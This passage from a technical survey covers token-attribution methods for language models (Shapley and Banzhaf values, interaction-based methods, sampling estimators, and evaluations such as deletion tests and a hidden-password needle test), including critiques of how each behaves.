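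*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a pattern in the coefficients to reduce the number of model calls. When a set of tokens had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one of its tokens did too. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of them to predict the model's scores on randomly masked prompts, then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for the same faithfulness, and it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO. For reviews of 256 words, the number of calls in that comparison ranged from about 4,000 to 16,000.

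This pattern can appear even when no part of a phrase matters by itself. In the three-token example, no single token or pair has any effect without the rest, yet all seven non-empty sets have Fourier coefficients of the same size, 3/8. In the double negation "It is not unlikely", by contrast, the pair has a nonzero coefficient but the single words do not, so a tree that splits on one word at a time has nothing to guide its first split. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that their trees do poorly when large sets matter but their smaller parts don't.

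### AND and OR interactions

Harsanyi dividends describe redundancy awkwardly, because one repeated fact produces two positive numbers and a negative one. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) instead uses two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction takes effect when all its tokens are present, and an OR interaction when at least one is. The redundant game then has a single OR interaction of 2. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", "boring" and "disappointing" may form an OR interaction, since either word alone makes the review negative.

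Zheng and colleagues prove that the Shapley value splits both kinds of interaction equally among their tokens, and that the Banzhaf value gives each token in an s-token interaction 1/2^(s−1) of the interaction's value. Because Shapley values split both kinds equally, they can't distinguish redundant tokens from complementary ones.

The coalition scores don't determine how much of each effect to count as AND and how much as OR. The method splits each score into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of the interactions. The Shapley values are the same for any split, so the choice affects only the list of interactions. A short list is easier to read, but it doesn't prove that the model computes its answer from those interactions.

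Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, use AND and OR interactions to study supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. In one physics prompt, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together added 0.41 to the score of the next word, "acceleration". Zhang and colleagues report that a prompt typically has 50 to 150 interactions, which together match the model's scores on all 2ⁿ masked versions. The small number of interactions is more informative than the match, because a list with one interaction for every set of tokens can reproduce any scores. Finding the interactions exactly takes exponential computation, so they sampled some of the words in each prompt.

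They also found that many interactions look like noise. Most of those that disappeared during fine-tuning involved many words, had positive and negative effects that largely cancelled, and were less likely to occur in a second model. Before presenting one large interaction as the model's reasoning, an analyst should therefore check that other interactions don't largely cancel it.

### Grouping tokens into players

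An analyst can also use the structure of the text to decide which tokens belong together, instead of reporting interactions. *SYNTAXSHAP* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) keeps single words as players but limits the coalitions with a dependency tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar that usually has the main verb at its root. A coalition can include words from one level of the tree only if it includes every word from the levels above. In a ten-word sentence with one, three and six words on its levels, this leaves 40 coalitions for a word on the lowest level instead of 512. SyntaxSHAP then takes an unweighted average of the word's effects and does not satisfy the efficiency axiom.

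A serious side effect of the restriction is that the root receives credit only for the effect it has alone, because the only permitted coalition without the root is the empty one. If the three tokens in the example are the root and two words below it, the root gets 0 and the other two get 1 each, although the score depends equally on all three.

Amara and colleagues compared methods by keeping only the half of the words with the highest credit and measuring how much the probabilities of the model's top ten next words changed. Smaller changes are better.

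| Method | Mistral 7B, negation sentences | Mistral 7B, general statements | GPT-2, negation sentences | GPT-2, general statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxSHAP | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.273 | 0.350 |
| Single-token occlusion | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.239 | 0.257 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.251 | 0.283 |
| Random credit | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.501 | 0.572 |

Of these methods, SyntaxSHAP did best on Mistral 7B but did worse than occlusion and sampled Shapley values on GPT-2. On Mistral 7B, occlusion and sampled Shapley values did worse than assigning credit at random, which raises doubts about the test as well as the methods. The results don't establish that the words grouped by grammar are the ones a model uses together.

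In tables, the fields are more obvious groups. TabSHAP, by Chaudhary and colleagues, masks whole fields by leaving them out. The shortened row is still a valid list of fields, although it may be unusual input for a model fine-tuned on complete rows. The score is the similarity between the model's class probabilities for the shortened row and for the full one, so it measures how much a field matters but not which class it favours.

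TabSHAP values a field by comparing the average score of sampled coalitions that contain it with the average of those that don't. Despite the method's name, this doesn't give exact Shapley values, as Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge. The result is closer to a Banzhaf value because TabSHAP samples coalitions uniformly, apart from a few that it always includes. It then subtracts the smallest field value from every field's value and rescales the results to add up to one. The least important field therefore always receives zero, even if the model uses it. If all fields were equally important, the rescaled values would reflect only sampling noise.

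For ordinary text, Zheng and colleagues ask when a phrase's credit differs from the sum of its words' credits. They give the phrase a proportional share of each interaction that contains all of it, so a two-token phrase receives two fifths of a five-token interaction. The difference from the sum comes only from interactions that contain some of the phrase's words but not all. If no such interactions exist, the phrase is a natural unit by this definition.

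Zheng and colleagues turned this into a measure of the share of interaction strength around a phrase that comes from interactions containing the whole phrase. On BERT-large, fine-tuned to judge film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which includes only part of the film title *Blair Witch*, scored 0.425. The measure could help an analyst choose players, but they limited each sentence to ten words because the number of masked prompts doubles with each added word.

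Summing the Shapley values of a phrase's words can give the phrase a different credit than masking it as one player. Suppose an interaction involves k words of the phrase and m words outside it. The summed values include k/(k + m) of the interaction, while the phrase as a single player receives 1/(1 + m). These shares are equal only if k = 1 or m = 0, so the difference comes from interactions between two or more words of the phrase and at least one word outside it.

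In the three-token example, merging the first two tokens gives the pair 1.5 points instead of the 2 it would receive under Zheng and colleagues' definition, and raises the third token's credit from 1 to 1.5. The effect grows with the number of tokens merged. If six tokens of a name act together with one other word, they receive six sevenths of the credit as separate players but only half as a single player. A tokenizer that splits a name into more tokens can therefore make the name look more important without changing the prompt's meaning.

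An analyst should choose the players, the units of text that receive credit, before seeing the attribution scores. Larger units avoid prompts that contain half a number or half a name, but they hide how the tokens within each unit contribute. Kang and colleagues used words for reviews and sentences for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sentences. Whole sentences are sensible units for finding which fact mattered, but a question about a negation needs single words.

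### Interactions that masking creates

All the masking-based methods in this section still have the replacement problem. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues replaced text with an unknown-word token, and Zhang and colleagues used a fixed embedding meant to carry no information. Amara and colleagues blocked attention, and Chaudhary and colleagues deleted whole fields. Reporting interactions or merging tokens doesn't separate the effect of losing content from the model's response to the replacement, blocking or deletion itself.

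A masking artifact can look like an interaction. In the earlier ten-token example, masking any one token lowers the score by 2 points and masking more has no further effect, so the score is 2 points higher only when all ten tokens are present. Ten tokens that work only together would produce the same pattern. The Banzhaf value gives each token about 0.004 points of false credit, compared with 0.2 for the Shapley value. SPEX would also barely detect this artifact, because nearly all the prompts it scores contain many masks.

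The artifact of the missing quotation mark, by contrast, belongs to a single token, so the Banzhaf value includes it in full, as occlusion and the Shapley value do. A high R² doesn't rule out such an artifact, because the artifact is part of the scores the explanation has to predict.

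## Estimating Shapley values with a limited number of model calls

Computing an exact Shapley value requires scoring every coalition, and each added player doubles the number of coalitions. Ten players form 1,024, which is manageable, and twenty form about a million. At 100 prompts per second, scoring the flight prompt's 2⁴⁹ coalitions would take about 178,000 years. For prompts of ordinary length, analysts therefore have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and some estimates published as Shapley values converge to a different quantity.

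### Sampling orders

The most direct estimate follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over joining orders:

1. Shuffle the players into a random order.
2. Start from the reference and restore the players in that order, scoring the prompt after each one.
3. Credit each player with the change in score when it joins.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each player's changes.

All orders share the reference and the complete prompt, so m orders need at most m(n − 1) + 2 model calls. The standard error of a player's estimated Shapley value is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of its m recorded changes.

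Mohammadi's 1,000 orders for 49 players come to about 48,000 calls, or nearly seven hours at half a second each. The *Shapley Value Sampling* page for Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, gives a default of 25 orders, which would take 1,202 calls and ten minutes. But the changes for the price of Flight A had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, so with 25 orders the standard error would be 0.12 for a Shapley value of 0.19. The 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.43, too wide to establish even that the price counts in favour of Flight A. Halving the standard error would take four times as many orders.

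The changes within one order always sum to v(N), so the estimates satisfy efficiency after a single order, and an analyst can't judge their accuracy by adding them up. In the redundant game, a single order gives one token 2 points and the other 0, although both Shapley values are 1.

The errors in different tokens' estimates are also correlated. After 25 orders of the redundant game, each token's estimate has a standard error of 0.2. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.4, rather than the 0.28 expected from independent errors, because whatever one token gains the other loses. To check whether one token outranks another, an analyst should compute the difference within each order and estimate the standard error from the spread of those differences.

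Pairing each sampled order with its reverse can reduce the sampling error. In the redundant game, an order and its reverse together give each token exactly 1. Such a pair also captures any interaction between two players exactly, because the player that joins first in one order joins second in the other. Interactions among three or more players still leave sampling error.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates all the values at once by regression. It fits a model that gives each token a fixed number of points to the scores of sampled coalitions, and weights a coalition of s players by

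(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the reference and the complete prompt, so the fit has to match those two scores exactly. In a prompt of 49 players, the coalitions with one player have 12.5 times the total weight of those with 24. Fitted to every coalition, the regression gives the exact Shapley values, whereas other weights lead to other values, as Covert and Lee explain in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020). With a sample of coalitions, the result is an estimate with its own bias and variance, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among the method's properties. Each score helps to estimate every player's value, so the method can make better use of a small budget. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found penalized regression much more accurate than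 order sampling on two decision trees, one using ten features and the other using three out of 100. Order sampling worked well for small or nearly linear models.

### A Shapley tool that performs occlusion

Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP always scores the n prompts that lack exactly one token, then adds a random sample of other coalitions. A token's credit is the mean score of the sampled coalitions that contain it minus the mean score of those that don't. TabSHAP uses much the same formula.

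If the budget covers only the leave-one-out prompts, just one of them lacks token i, and the other n − 1 contain it. Write Lⱼ for the left-out effect of token j, so that the prompt without j scores f(N) − Lⱼ. The estimate for token i is then

[f(N) − mean of Lⱼ over all j ≠ i] − [f(N) − Lᵢ] = Lᵢ − mean of Lⱼ over all j ≠ i

This is occlusion with every score shifted by the same constant. It ranks tokens by the effect of leaving each one out, and its estimates always add up to zero, regardless of the total that should be divided among the tokens.

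Suppose a prompt has four tokens, two of which state the same fact. The score rises by 0.8 if at least one of those two is present and by 0.2 if a third token, a supporting detail, is present. The fourth token has no effect. The table also shows a Kernel SHAP fit to the same four prompts plus the reference and the complete prompt.

| Token | Left-out effect | Difference of means | Kernel SHAP fit | Shapley value |
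|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0 | −0.07 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second copy | 0 | −0.07 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Detail | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Irrelevant token | 0 | −0.07 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both estimates rank the detail first and give the two copies the same value as the irrelevant token. The Kernel SHAP values look more credible because they add up to the correct total of 1, but they are just the leave-one-out effects with 0.2 added to each. Kernel SHAP normally samples coalitions of other sizes too, which would reveal that the copies are redundant.

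This can happen without the user choosing it. An adaptation of TokenSHAP for financial news, shared on Hugging Face, has a default sampling ratio of zero, so it scores only the leave-one-out prompts. It then rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. In the four-token example, the detail would receive 1 and both copies of the decisive fact would receive 0. The algorithm in Horovicz and Goldshmidt's paper never draws a random coalition either, because it limits the total number of coalitions to n and there are already n leave-one-out prompts. This is probably a mistake, since the paper describes random samples in the text and varies the number of samples in an experiment.

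That experiment compared the estimates with what the paper calls the true Shapley values. Adding a few random coalitions could introduce noise without improving accuracy much, and the estimates became clearly better only when the sample included at least 40% of all coalitions. For a 20-token prompt, that would be about 419,000 prompts. The percentage is a poor guide for longer prompts, because the error of an average depends mainly on the number of coalitions sampled.

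An estimate doesn't necessarily converge to the Shapley value as the number of model calls grows. If every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, the difference of means converges to the Banzhaf value, which *Data Banzhaf* (2022) estimates with the same formula. The two values can rank tokens differently. Suppose five tokens together add 10 points, but only when all five are present, and a sixth adds 1 point in any context. Each of the five has a Shapley value of 2 and a Banzhaf value of 0.625, so they rank above the sixth token by Shapley value but below it by Banzhaf value.

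The adaptation on Hugging Face instead draws each random coalition by first choosing its size at random. With 49 tokens, coalitions that contain a given token have about 32 tokens on average, and those that lack it have about 17. Even an irrelevant token then receives credit, because when that token is included, more of the others are too, on average. If each token's effect doesn't depend on the other tokens, all tokens receive roughly the same extra credit, and the rescaling removes it. If tokens interact, the extra credit can change the ranking.

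### Random replies

All of this assumes that a coalition has one fixed score, which isn't true when a model samples its replies at random. Naudot and colleagues examine four variants of their llmSHAP method under these conditions. The first computes the Shapley formula over all coalitions and makes a new call every time a coalition appears. The second caches each coalition's result and reuses it. The third uses a sliding window, masking only combinations of neighbouring players and averaging each player's results over all the windows that contain it, and the fourth is leave-one-out.

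| Variant | Calls for 10 players | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions, new calls | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All coalitions, cached | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Window of three players | At most 64 with caching | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries for symmetry and null players apply only if the measured scores satisfy the axiom's condition. For a null player, this means that adding the player leaves every sampled score exactly the same. An irrelevant symptom in a medical prompt will rarely meet that condition when the replies vary, so its estimate will usually differ from zero. Naudot and colleagues do not claim that such exact matches are likely.

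To show what the sliding window breaks, they use a game with four players in which the coalitions {a, b} and {b, c} score 1, all four players together score 2, and every other coalition scores 0. Players a and c are interchangeable. The window has two players. The proof in the paper treats each window as if the other players were absent, whereas the algorithm keeps them present. Working through both versions gives these values:

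| Method | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Window, other players absent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
| Window, other players present | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/4 |

Efficiency and symmetry fail either way. For prompts, a more practical concern is that a window of three can't mask both copies of a fact that appears twice, twenty words apart. One copy is always present when the other is masked, so both receive zero, as with leave-one-out.

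Naudot and colleagues tested the variants by asking OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to diagnose a hypothetical patient from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms, treating each symptom as a player. They set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to 0.2. They then compared the other variants with the one that made new calls. The cached values agreed with it most consistently. Agreement for leave-one-out varied considerably with the number of symptoms, and the three-symptom window was in between. Running times grew exponentially for the two variants that used all coalitions and roughly linearly for the other two.

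The test supports caching to save calls, but it covered only one model and short lists. It measured agreement by cosine similarity, which compares only the proportions of the values. In the complementary game, for example, leave-one-out gives 2 and 2 where the Shapley values are 1 and 1, and cosine similarity counts this as perfect agreement. The values used as the standard also contained random error.

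### What caching does to the error

Caching restores the sum because the shared draws cancel, but it doesn't reduce the error in any one value. The exact formula for a single token uses each coalition's score only once, so a stored draw is no more accurate than a new one. Any unusual reply to a coalition that enters the cache stays there. Naudot and colleagues warn that cached results can make a model look less random than it is in use.

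Averaging the scores of several replies per coalition reduces the error. It doesn't restore efficiency if each calculation uses new replies, but an analyst can avoid this problem by storing each coalition's average and reusing it.

Some coalitions are worth scoring more often than others. Suppose a prompt has ten players and every score has an independent random error of the same size. About 86% of the resulting variance in a player's Shapley value comes from four scores: the reference, the player alone, the prompt without it, and the complete prompt. Across all ten players, these scores come from 22 different prompts. Scoring each of them ten times instead of once adds 198 calls and roughly halves the error. Halving the error by drawing more replies for every coalition would take 3,072 extra calls.

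The choice of estimator also affects robustness to noise. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) added random noise to coalition scores and found that a regression method for Banzhaf values was more robust than the alternatives it tested.

### Scoring a generated reply

Much of this randomness comes from scoring replies by their text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt measure the similarity between replies using TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rarer words more weight. Naudot and colleagues compare sentence embeddings, which are meant to represent meaning, so two replies can count as similar even when they share few words. Both methods require the model to write a new reply for each masked prompt.

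A similarity score can miss a large effect. In the flight prompt, masking the price lowered the probability of "A" from 0.438 to about 0.11. If the model always gives its more likely answer, it replies "B" with and without the price, so the similarity is perfect and the price has a left-out effect of zero, even though the log-odds changed by 1.88. If the model instead samples in proportion to its probabilities, two replies to the unmasked prompt differ 49% of the time. Scoring several replies to the unmasked prompt against each other shows how much they vary without any masking.

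Similarity also doesn't show the direction of an effect. The original reply has the highest possible similarity to itself, so no left-out effect can be negative. A token that made the original reply less likely can still receive positive credit, because masking it changes the reply's wording.

The log-probability score measures how likely the model is to produce the original reply after each masked prompt. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documentation lists it as the default. A reply's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the earlier part of the reply. This method doesn't sample new replies, and the sign of a token's attribution shows whether the token made the original reply more or less likely.

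But this score depends on the exact wording. If masking a word leads the model to write "the cheaper flight" instead of "Flight A", the log probability falls even though the recommendation is the same. Small changes also add up in long replies. If the log probability of each of 100 tokens falls by 0.05, the total falls by 5. In "Flight A, because Flight A is cheaper", the model can copy the second "A" from the first, so the prompt's influence on the choice appears mainly at the first "A". For a question with two possible answers, their log-odds are the clearest score. Some commercial models return only text, so their replies have to be scored by similarity or classification.

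### What to report

The number of coalitions sampled at each size is one of the most useful figures an analyst can publish. If every masked prompt lacks exactly one token, the tool has performed occlusion, whatever the tool is called. Order sampling samples each size equally often, whereas including each of 49 players with probability 1/2 produces coalitions of 18 to 31 players about 95% of the time, so almost none of the sampled prompts are close to complete.

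The total number of coalitions should count distinct prompts, since sampling 1,000 orderings of the same two tokens still produces only four. For short inputs, scoring every coalition is often simpler than sampling. The *References* page for MLLM-SHAP, a tool for explaining language models, warns that the tool's approximations may work poorly on short inputs because they run out of different masks.

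For generated replies, the report should also give the temperature, the number of replies drawn per coalition, and whether the calculation reused them. Each value should have a standard error, but s/√m misses part of the error when different orders reuse the same stored reply. Repeating the whole attribution several times, with new coalitions and an empty cache, captures the randomness from sampling both coalitions and replies. This also works for regression and differences of means. The standard deviation of a token's value across those runs estimates the standard error of a single run.

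## Testing an attribution where the answer is known

The usual test of an attribution is a deletion test like the one Kim and colleagues ran, which masks the tokens with the most credit and records how fast the score falls. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) runs this test on whole sentences, replacing them one after another with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked.

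Two other common measures mask the chosen text all at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked features, and sufficiency as the drop when only those features remain.

### Why deletion tests are circular

None of these tests needs a known answer, because the model's response to masking serves as the standard. That response includes any masking artifacts.

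Suppose a prompt quotes someone who calls Flight A cheap, and the word "cheap" adds 0.6 to the log-odds of "A". The closing quotation mark is irrelevant to the choice, but replacing it with an underscore leaves the quotation open and lowers the log-odds by 1. Occlusion and Shapley values therefore both rank the quotation mark first. A deletion test that masks the top-ranked token with the same underscore records a drop of 1, so it rates this attribution above a correct one, which would rank "cheap" first and produce a drop of only 0.6.

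No method can beat occlusion on a test that masks only the top-ranked token, because occlusion by definition ranks first the token whose masking lowers the score most. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) makes this objection to Drop@1, the fall in a reply's log probability after removing the top-ranked passage.

Replacing the token with something other than an underscore exposes artifacts that only the underscore causes. It doesn't help with the quotation mark, because a random word in its place also leaves the quotation open. The analyst can instead rewrite the quotation as reported speech, which keeps the content and needs no quotation marks. If the score hardly changes, the credit for the mark was an artifact. Since this rewrite changes several words at once, the analyst should also try one that changes as many words but keeps the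 marks, to see how much the score varies with wording alone.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the replacement matters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the most credit, then either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They measured how much of the prediction survived:

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score of an empty input) / (score of the full input − score of an empty input)

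In Basu and Chakraborty's illustration, a model rates a film review positive with probability 0.78, and an empty input gives 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which retains 0.22 of the 0.28 difference, or 79%. When other words replace the removed ones, retention is 39%. To test whether the chosen words are better than chance, Basu and Chakraborty compare them with 50 random sets of the same size and report the win rate, the share of random sets that the chosen words beat.

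They tested attention and gradient scores on seven models and four English datasets. For attention scores from Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion, much better than chance, and 42.6% with replacement, worse than chance. But switching between deletion and replacement moved only 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold for positive evidence. With deletion, 18 of the 56 attention and gradient results were below 50%, a few of them by about a point or less.

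The random sets remove part of the circularity. They mask the same number of tokens, so a distortion that depends only on that number affects both sets equally. Comparing against random sets can change the conclusion. In one test on chains of thought from Llama-70B, the top-ranked steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%, because removing random steps usually did at least as much damage. An artifact tied to one token, such as the quotation mark, still goes undetected.

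Comparisons between methods can also be misleading when a test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, as Zhao and Shan's test of ReAGent does. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that such a test keeps more of the prompt for methods with higher average scores. If a method gave every token a score of 0.9, the test would keep 90% of the text, and the method would appear to have found sufficient evidence even though it had not ranked the tokens. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that brings their average to a common target. After this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency in their experiments with Llama and Mistral.

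### A needle in irrelevant text

A stronger test uses a prompt whose answer can come from only one place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, NeurIPS 2025) hid a secret message in long passages about other subjects. The message gives the password to "the zone of Hagazin" as "Yin", and the prompt ends by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they attributed the output token "Yin" to the prompt's tokens.

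Their measure is the hit ratio:

hit ratio = credit for the system prompt, secret message and query / total credit

The system prompt contains general instructions, such as to keep replies short. If every token received the same credit, the hit ratio would equal the share of the prompt taken up by the three relevant parts. This chance level is 7.5% for a 1,000-token prompt, in which about 75 tokens count as relevant.

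Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with 500 to 4,000 tokens of context. The table gives hit ratios in percent, averaged over the positions of the message. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient, and TDD uses the next-token predictions implied by the model's internal states. AtMan changes the attention given to individual tokens, and AT2 learns from masking experiments how much weight to give each part of the attention mechanism. ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

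| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| GradNorm | 11.49 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 2.28 |
| Gradient times input | 12.20 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 1.68 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 10.83 | 7.29 | 3.37 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 14.82 | 9.91 | 5.24 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 16.69 | 12.67 | 4.34 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 18.27 | 12.28 | 6.62 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 31.72 | 25.54 | 18.83 |

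All the hit ratios fall as the prompt grows, and Zhang and colleagues report that several methods approach chance beyond 2,000 tokens. They also tested Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 10,000 tokens, and no existing method had a hit ratio above 5.6%. This result is the basis for their claim that over 90% of the credit can go to irrelevant text.

Part of this decline comes from the measure, because the hit ratio expected by chance also falls as the prompt gets longer. TokenSHAP's hit ratio was 2.4 times chance at 1,000 tokens, 4.0 times at 2,000 and 2.8 times at 4,000, so relative to chance it did no worse in the longest prompt than in the shortest. Gradient times input fell from 1.6 times chance to slightly below chance.

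Small errors also add up when the credits are shares of a total, because shares can't be negative and so the errors can't cancel. Suppose that in a 4,000-token prompt the 75 relevant tokens have a total credit of 1, and each of the other 3,925 has a random error with an average size of 0.001. The errors would typically add up to less than 0.1 if they kept their signs, but without signs they add up to about 3.9, which makes the hit ratio only 20%. TokenSHAP's credits sum to zero when it scores only leave-one-out prompts, so they can't be rescaled to sum to one unless the analyst first shifts them or drops their signs. Either step can give irrelevant tokens positive credit.

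A good ranking can therefore have a low hit ratio. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found similar dilution when tracing a model's knowledge to its training documents. The evidence was concentrated in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole text obscured it with noise. With only the highest token scores, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

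But Zhang and colleagues also found errors that didn't look random. Much of the misplaced credit went to common function words such as "the" and "of" and to sentence boundaries.

### Are the distractors really irrelevant?

The hit ratio counts all credit for the distractors as an error, on the premise that they have "zero causal influence on the output". The distractors do not contain the password, but they lengthen the prompt and move the secret message further from the question. Suppose the probability of "Yin" is 0.99 without the distractors and 0.90 with them. The distractors then lower its log-odds by about 2.4, so a correct attribution relative to the prompt without them would give them a total of about −2.4. A hit ratio based on absolute values would count this credit as an error.

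Zhang and colleagues found that models consistently preferred the first of three contradictory passwords in the prompt, which is evidence that position matters. An analyst can test the premise by replacing the distractors with different text of the same length to see whether their content matters, and then removing them to see the effect of their length.

The measure is also too lenient. Credit for any word in the system prompt or the query counts as correct, so an attribution with all its credit on "You are a helpful AI chat bot" and none on the secret message would have a perfect hit ratio. A stricter test would report the share of credit on the secret message, and on the password in particular.

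### Attention bias optimization

Zhang and colleagues propose attention bias optimization, or ABO, as a more accurate alternative. It adds an adjustable number αᵢ to the model's attention scores for each input token i, using the same number in every layer. It then searches for the values that minimize

−log p(target token) + λ Σ σ(αᵢ)

The first term rewards attention that makes the target token more likely. In the second term, σ converts each α into a number between 0 and 1, so the penalty is lower when fewer tokens get extra attention. The penalty's strength, λ, ranged from 0.1 to 1. The optimized biases are the attribution, and the method never removes a token.

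ABO had the highest hit ratio in every setting, but scattering credit lowers this ratio, and only ABO has a penalty that discourages scattering. Even with this advantage, ABO gave about 85% of its credit to the distractors at 10,000 tokens. Unlike occlusion, which finds tokens whose absence would make the answer less likely, ABO finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more.

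A pruning experiment gives stronger evidence for ABO, because pruning depends only on how the tokens rank. Zhang and colleagues removed the 95% of tokens with the least credit from long question-answering prompts. Qwen3-14B then answered 51.2% of the questions correctly with ABO's ranking, compared with 36.2% for AT2, the next best method. When they removed only half the tokens, the two methods performed almost equally well. This comparison did not include TokenSHAP.

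The needle test doesn't show whether sampling coalitions improves on occlusion. It leaves out ordinary occlusion, for which AtMan is the closest substitute. AtMan had a higher hit ratio than TokenSHAP in nine of the twelve combinations of model and input length, but TokenSHAP was ahead at the longest length for each model. TokenSHAP's estimator relies heavily on leave-one-out prompts, and with a 4,000-token input it can sample little else. Exact Shapley values might do much better or worse.

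### Evaluations from 2026

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare occlusion with several other methods, including their own version of input marginalization. Their method computes a token's credit as the log probability of the reply after the intact prompt minus the log of the reply's weighted average probability over all replacement tokens. Kim and colleagues took the weights from BERT, but this method takes them from the model under study. A left-to-right model doesn't directly give the probability of a word in the middle of a text, so the method multiplies each candidate's probability after the earlier words by the probability of the later words given that candidate, then rescales the products to sum to one. Suppose "late" has a probability of 0.05 after the earlier words and "cheap" has 0.02, but the later words have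 a probability of 0.0001 after "late" and 0.001 after "cheap". If these were the only candidates, "cheap" would receive a weight of 0.8 and "late" 0.2.

Shilpika and colleagues tested six models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. They compared their method with occlusion, LIME, gradient times input, ReAGent and gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at points between a baseline and the input. ReAGent did not run on the Llama model. Their four measures were comprehensiveness, sufficiency, the average drop as the top-ranked tokens are replaced one by one, and infidelity. Infidelity is the squared error from using the credits to predict how the score changes under random perturbations. For example, if two tokens have credits of 0.5 and 0.3, the predicted drop from masking both is 0.8. If the score actually drops by 1, the squared error is 0.04.

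They conclude that their method was usually better than the others or close to them. They give these results in charts without a table of values, and seven prompts are too few to settle small differences. None of the four measures uses a known answer, so an artifact that affects both an attribution and its test can still improve the result. The comparison includes LIME, which samples coalitions, but not sampled Shapley values. Gradient SHAP doesn't fill that gap because it never scores the model on a coalition. With seven prompts and no known answers, the comparison can't show whether sampling coalitions gives LIME an advantage over occlusion.

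One of Shilpika and colleagues' examples is more persuasive than the overall comparison, because it led to a prediction about ordinary text. In a prompt that began with "Passage", the token "age" had a negative score for Llama-3.2-1B, and the model preferred "entence", which suggested the word "Sentence". The model's original reply was garbled, but after they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", it gave a coherent reply with the correct year.

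Trinh and colleagues instead test whether a passage still gets credit when the model already knows its content. They fine-tuned models on cybersecurity documents, then asked 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with six segments, three from the training documents and three from documents the model had not seen. Without any context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, which confirms that the models had learned the material.

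They compared four methods on the models before fine-tuning. The gain from context is the accuracy with all segments minus the accuracy with none. The table shows how much of this gain the top-ranked segment recovers by itself and how much is lost when that segment is removed. The last column gives Drop@1 on HotpotQA, a separate dataset. All results are for Qwen3-8B, and higher numbers are better.

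| Method | Gain recovered by the top segment | Gain lost without it | Drop@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 92.24 |
| ContextCite | 0.53 | 0.21 | 45.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.49 | 0.19 | 3.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.44 | 88.65 |

AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, has the highest Drop@1, as the circularity argument predicts. But TracLLM chooses more useful segments when methods are judged by correct answers. In this study, TracLLM scores each segment by either its effect when used alone or twice the effect of leaving it out, whichever is larger. It can therefore find both redundant and complementary evidence without averaging over coalitions of segments.

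*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour predictor built from the distances between the model's internal representations of the reply and those of the context. It never scores a masked prompt, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison between occlusion and Shapley values over masked prompts. Its reported accuracy is 11% to 23% better than that of earlier methods on four benchmarks, but this improvement doesn't isolate the effect of averaging over coalitions.

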